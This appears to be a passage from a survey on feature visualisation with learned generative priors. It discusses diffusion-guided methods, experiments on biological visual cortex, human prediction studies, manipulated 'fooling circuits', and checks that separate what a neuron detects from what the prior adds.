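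where G(z, t) is the image that the model makes from the starting noise z and the prompt. The gradient has to pass through the whole diffusion process, so they use a fast version of the model with fewer than ten steps. They also draw new noise at each step of the search. With fixed noise, the prompt would fit that one starting point and lose the ability to produce varied images.

This avoids computing the neuron's gradient on noisy images, because the neuron only receives finished images. It also lets a researcher direct the search, for example by putting "the shape of" before the soft prompt. For the class "padlock", an ImageNet classifier's preferred images showed a wood pattern and no padlock, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background.

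*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi et al., 2025) restricts the search to real words. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills in the blanks in a sentence, and the search adjusts a few extra input vectors that influence which words BERT picks. The completed sentence becomes the prompt for Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The gradient that reached BERT through all these networks was too weak to guide the search, so *DEXTER* also trains the vectors to make BERT predict, for each blank, the word that has given the best average activation so far. A model that handles both images and text then describes what the classifier seems to respond to.

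One hundred people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps showing where a classifier's features respond in photographs. They preferred DEXTER for meaning and context, and DiffExplainer for shape, texture and colour. The preference for DiffExplainer makes sense because the vectors of its soft prompt can express visual qualities that have no common name.

Zhou and colleagues argue that any prompt loses information. Each prompt defines a density of images, and prompts can produce only a small part of all possible densities. If the target isn't among them, even the best prompt's density has to diverge further from the prior than the target does to reach the same average activation. The extra divergence is at least the distance between the prompt's density and the target, by the identity from the previous section on EnergyDPS. The argument is sound, but the size of the loss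 depends on the feature. It may be larger for a middle-layer feature that responds to a texture that is hard to put into words than for a class with a name, such as "padlock".

Their evidence is consistent with this. For a feature that seems to detect wing-like shapes, DEXTER's best image reached an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DiffExplainer reached high activations, but its images often showed something quite different from the photographs that activate the feature most. The DEXTER result comes from a single feature, in an experiment by the developers of a competing method.

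If a neuron responds to several kinds of picture, a prompt search should tend to settle on the kind that excites it most, because the search selects for the highest average activation. Fresh noise then varies the details of that kind, but to find the others, a researcher would need to repeat the search from different starting prompts.

### Models of the visual cortex

Neuroscientists use guided diffusion to find images that excite neurons. They train a network to predict a neuron's responses to photographs, then search for an image that maximises the prediction. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues did this with recordings from 1,244 neurons in macaque V4, a middle stage of visual processing. Their diffusion model produces colour images 256 pixels wide, which the program reduces to 100 by 100 greyscale pixels before passing them to the network.

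An image can produce a high predicted response because of quirks in the predictive network that the real neuron doesn't share. One study tested for this by training two kinds of network on the same neurons, generating images with one and measuring the predicted response in the other. The test used 90 neurons, selected because both kinds of network predicted their responses well. Images from guided diffusion transferred better between the two architectures than images from gradient ascent on pixels. This makes it more likely that they would also excite the real neurons, though a second network's prediction is only a substitute for a recording.

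Their method was 4.7 times faster than gradient ascent, whereas EnergyDPS took twice as long as MACO, so the speed of guided diffusion relative to optimisation depends heavily on the settings of both. Speed matters in these experiments because researchers want to show the images to the same animal while the electrodes are still recording from the same neurons.

*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) applies guidance to whole regions of the human visual cortex. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) uses the same framework with a newer model of the brain's responses. For each group of regions, it generates 200 images and displays the five with the highest predicted activation. The categories in these images match earlier findings for those regions, but selecting only the top five probably makes the displayed images less varied than the full set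 of samples. *MindPilot* (2026) uses recordings of electrical brain activity to guide a diffusion model while the experiment is running.

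## Do the images show what the neuron detects or what the prior adds?

The images show both what the neuron detects and what the prior adds, but an image alone doesn't show which parts came from which. Several experiments suggest that the target neuron controls the main content, even under a strong prior. The details are less trustworthy, because a prior adds whatever usually appears with that content in photographs. It can also exclude unnatural patterns that strongly activate the neuron. Researchers therefore dispute how faithfully an image reflects what activates the neuron.

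### What a prior can add

In their work on DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image synthesised for a "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, one can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But DGN-AM's generator learned from photographs, so it is likely to put grass under a lawn mower even if the neuron doesn't respond to it.

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places the methods on a spectrum from weak to strong priors. Weak priors avoid misleading correlations but give images with less connection to real use. Learned priors are near the other end, next to simply searching a dataset. They give the most photorealistic images, but it is unclear what came from the network and what from the prior.

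Even a perfect sampler has this problem. Take again the target p(x) exp(βa(x)). Split the image into content c, which affects the activation, and detail d, which doesn't. The target then becomes

q(c, d) ∝ p(c) exp(βa(c)) · p(d|c)

The neuron changes how often each kind of content appears, but the details that accompany that content follow the prior exactly. If 90% of the lawn mowers in photographs stand on grass, 90% of those in the sampled images will too, even if the neuron doesn't respond to grass.

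Now suppose grass does raise the activation, by an amount Δ. The odds of grass increase by a factor of exp(βΔ). With βΔ = 1, the share of mowers on grass rises from 90% to 96%. Four images would all contain grass 66% of the time if grass had no effect on the activation and 85% of the time if it had this effect, so four images with grass are weak evidence either way.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows that very different pictures can activate a feature about equally. They gave their diffusion sampler, EnergyDPS, a second term that rewarded images for matching a text prompt about a great white shark. Across four images, the chosen feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the score for matching the prompt rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the subject changed greatly. When they rewarded similarity to a reference image instead, the samples came to resemble that image at about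 the same activation. They meant this as a warning against adding other goals to the search, but it also applies to a prior, because a prior favours some pictures over others. The pattern that excites the feature may still be present in all of these images, perhaps as a texture or shape that a viewer would overlook.

### What a prior can hide

Suppose adding an unnatural pattern to an image would raise a neuron's activation from 16 to 26 but make the image e¹⁰⁰ times less probable under the prior. With β = 5, the higher activation increases the image's weight by a factor of e⁵⁰. The patterned image is therefore still e⁵⁰ times less probable than the original, and a correct sampler would practically never produce it.

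Zhou and colleagues still use natural images as the reference because people can perceive and interpret them and because the network under study was trained to represent them. As with fooling images, these are good reasons if the aim is to understand how the network processes photographs, but not if the aim is security research. Zhou and colleagues also concede that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

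Their answer is weaker for patterns that do occur in photographs but that people can't see. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, raise the possibility that networks are sensitive to imperceptible features, as adversarial examples (images with changes too small to notice that still mislead a network) might suggest. A perfect prior would reproduce such features along with the rest of the photograph, but a viewer would probably attribute the activation to the visible object. An imperfect prior might remove them. For example, the DAE in PPGN-x averages away faint specks, while a diffusion model that ends at a low noise level can keep them.

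### Does the content follow the neuron?

The DGN-AM experiments with cut-up, recoloured and blurred training photographs showed that changing the target network can greatly change the images. It would make little difference if the prior determined the content. Nguyen and colleagues also followed one classifier through its training, using the same generator throughout. The images were blurry at first and became clearer over the first 200,000 training steps, as the classifier's accuracy rose.

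Early in training, the images for the "swimming trunks" neuron showed people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 steps, they showed the trunks themselves. The generator could draw the trunks without the ocean, so the ocean in the early images probably reflected what the neuron responded to at the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained one classifier on 10% of the ImageNet photographs and another on 25%. These classifiers were 20.2% and 31.5% accurate on new photographs, compared with 57.4% for the fully trained network. The images generated for them were recognisable but worse than those for the fully trained network. Image quality therefore depends partly on what the network has learned, although the poorer images for GoogLeNet and ResNet suggest that it may also depend on how well the prior suits the network.

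PPGNs gave similarly mixed results for categories that were not in the generator's training set. With a scene classifier as the condition network, Nguyen and colleagues obtained realistic pictures of classes such as "alley" and "hotel room". With a captioning network, the sampler failed to produce good pictures of "people" and "giraffe", though the captioning network's susceptibility to fooling images may also have contributed. As with ResNet, a poor picture isn't good evidence about what the network has learned.

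### Can people predict the neuron's response?

A faithful image should help a person predict how the neuron will respond to new photographs. Borowski and colleagues tested this with feature maps from many layers of Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated a feature map strongly and others that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either synthetic images or photographs.

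The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people. Participants did slightly better on feature maps that looked especially easy to interpret than on randomly selected ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

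The 82% result is good evidence that synthetic images carry information about a network's response to photographs. The advantage of real photographs is harder to interpret, because the references and the new photographs both came from the same collection and had extreme activations. A participant could pick the new picture of a lawn mower on grass because it resembled the references, without knowing whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass.

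Zimmermann and colleagues introduced a task in 2021 that comes closer to testing causes. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it, participants see the same photograph twice, with a square covering a different part each time, and judge which version activates the unit more. Both versions show the same scene, so general resemblance is little help, and participants have to know which part matters for the activation.

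*Sparks of Explainability* reports a study that used this task to evaluate MACO, which optimises an image directly. The study had 174 online participants, three networks and four conditions, including one without visualisation. Both the type of visualisation and the network had a statistically significant effect on the odds of a correct answer. However, the study covered only output units, which stand for named classes and are therefore easier to guess than hidden units.

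*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects to a task of Zimmermann and colleagues that, like Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, uses strongly and weakly activating reference images. In one trial, the weakly activating images make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector, so a participant can find the right answer without being able to say what the unit does detect. To check for this shortcut, the paper replaced the strongly activating references with images that carry almost no information about the feature. If the task measured only understanding, participants' accuracy should then drop to 50%.

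The objection can't explain all of Borowski and colleagues' results. In one condition, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so they couldn't use this shortcut. They still chose correctly in 65% of trials with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

None of the synthetic images in these prediction tests came from a generator or a denoiser. Borowski and colleagues used the method of Olah and colleagues, which relies on hand-made priors. The ratings of EnergyDPS images did not test prediction. A learned prior might help people predict responses, because its images look like the photographs in the test, or mislead them by adding irrelevant details. The task with covered photographs would be a good test of which happens.

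### Can a network make its visualisations misleading?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test images. To show that this is possible, they built a "fooling circuit" from six units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. A small classifier E outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualisation. Two further units combine these signals with a large constant k, and a third adds up the results:

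B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. For a visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. With k = 100, D = 20 and F = 5, A is 5 for a photograph and 20 for a visualisation. Activation maximisation therefore produces a picture of a doughnut, although in photographs the unit responds only to feathers.

They applied the circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 and could make each one show another unit's picture or the Mona Lisa. The classifier E was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

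Their other method needs no classifier. It adds a unit that is inactive for all training images and activates only when its filter's response exceeds the highest value found for natural images. Visualisations usually cause much stronger activations than photographs do, so they activate the added unit. With this method, all 512 units in one ResNet layer gave nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change.

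These tricks may be harder to use against a learned prior, but they could still work. The fooling circuit has to tell visualisations from photographs, which is easy when the search starts from random pixels and ends in an artificial-looking image. The finished images of a good diffusion model would be harder to recognise. But a sampler like EnergyDPS also feeds the target network blurry estimates early in the run, which the circuit might recognise, and an attacker who knows which prior the researcher uses could train the classifier on that prior's output. If the finished picture of a doughnut passed for a photograph, unit A would respond to it as F does, and A's low activation would expose the trick.

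The silent units are less of a problem for samplers that keep activations within the natural range. EnergyDPS roughly matched the activations of the top photographs, so it would be less likely to activate an added unit. Direct optimisation often produces much higher activations. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) optimised images for channels inside Stable Diffusion, and one channel reached an activation of 14.3, although its normal range was 3 to 5. They interpret such results as adversarial maxima of channels that respond to several unrelated things.

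Few networks contain a deliberate trap, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks process visualisations and natural images differently. A good visualisation of a cat neuron should activate much the same units as a photograph of a cat. For each layer, they measured how similar the activations are for two photographs of the same class, which sets an upper limit, and for photographs of different classes. They found that networks process visualisations largely along different paths from natural images, and concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion seems too strong, since participants in Borowski and colleagues' experiments did use visualisations to predict responses to photographs. But the finding is a good reason not to treat a visualisation as a typical input.

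A learned prior should do better on this test because its images are more like photographs. For PPGNs, though, part of the improvement would come from how the generator was trained. Its training rewards images whose AlexNet features match those of a photograph, so a PPGN image should activate AlexNet fairly naturally even if it contains details that don't matter to the neuron. The test would be more informative on a network that wasn't used to train the generator.

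Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include black-box networks in general. A learned prior is unlikely to remove this limit, because even realistic images that strongly activate a neuron don't determine how it responds to other images.

### Tests on living brains

An experimenter can test an image for a biological neuron by showing it to the animal and recording the response. In 2019, Ponce and colleagues evolved images for visual neurons with a deep generative network, using the recorded responses to choose which images to develop further. Closed-loop searches like this avoid errors from a computer model of the neuron, but Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, point out that they require many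 repeated measurements. The generator also limits which images can be tested. A strong response shows that the whole image drives the neuron, but not which of its details are necessary.

Shinkle and Lescroart used random changes to the image as a simple prior, instead of a generative one. They worked with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. They fitted a linear model to recordings of people watching film clips, to predict each voxel's response from about 78,000 features of Inception V3, an image classifier. They then optimised images for the predicted response over 2,500 steps.

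Images for voxels in face-selective regions contained eyes and mouths, while those for scene-selective regions contained buildings and streets. With no generator to supply them, these objects must have come from the classifier's features and the weights fitted to the brain data. This supports the view that recognisable content can reflect the target and not just a learned image prior.

Shinkle and Lescroart also made images for five whole regions and showed them to two participants in the scanner. In both people, four of the five regions responded most strongly to their own images. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and in only one region, a face-selective area, for the other. They then made images from the average predictions for four people and showed these images to four others. Three regions responded significantly more to their own images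 than to those for other regions.

These groups are small, and the comparisons were between synthetic images for different regions. The results are so far good evidence that the images target the right regions, but they don't show whether ordinary photographs would have worked as well. The images also reflect what Inception V3 learned from photographs, which may differ from what the brain region responds to.

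### Checks on a particular image

Repeating the search with a different prior is one way to separate the neuron's contribution from the prior's. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained on 70,000 pictures of faces. The average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the NRQM score barely changed (6.78 and 6.74). They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. Both scores measure image quality, so comparing what the images show would be more useful. If a round shape is a wheel under one prior and an eye under the other, the neuron may respond to the shape rather than to either object.

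Content that appears under both priors is more likely to come from the neuron, but two priors trained on photographs can add the same content. A hand-made prior is a useful third because it doesn't tend to put grass under lawn mowers, though its results need checking too. In one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's tests, stronger hand-made penalties turned a muddy texture into a clean, cable-like structure. The penalties alone could have produced the clean lines, but training images that activated the same feature were also consistent with a cable.

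Comparing optimised images with top dataset images can also help correct a mistaken interpretation. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose optimised image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several different images, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mainly to fur texture. The dataset images broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

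Optimised images are sometimes clearer than dataset images. For one feature, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found that the dataset images shared no object or texture, only an arrangement along the same diagonal. The optimised images showed coloured strokes in that direction, which made the pattern much easier to recognise.

Every image should be shown with its activation. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start each search from an image that the diffusion model drew with the target feature artificially strengthened. For a feature that seems to detect human figures, one setting produced a clear figure with an activation of 6.7. Another produced a plain picture much like the starting image, with an activation of only 1.8, so we can learn little about the feature from that picture.

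The most direct check is to remove a detail and measure the activation again. For the lawn mower, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Record the neuron's activation for the generated image.
2. Replace the grass with another plausible surface, such as gravel, and record the activation again.
3. Restore the grass, replace the mower with another machine, and record the activation once more.
4. Repeat the changes on real photographs of lawn mowers.

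If removing the grass lowers the activation from 16 to 15.8 and removing the mower lowers it to 4, the grass probably came from the prior. Whatever replaces the removed detail has to look natural, because a grey patch could itself affect the neuron. If the neuron responds to either of two details, removing only one can cause a misleadingly small drop, so the researcher should also remove both together.

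The same approach works for properties that aren't visible in a single picture. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities, and the frames didn't follow each other smoothly. Their method could have caused this, since it had no prior for movement. But when they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's classification hardly changed, so the network didn't use their order.
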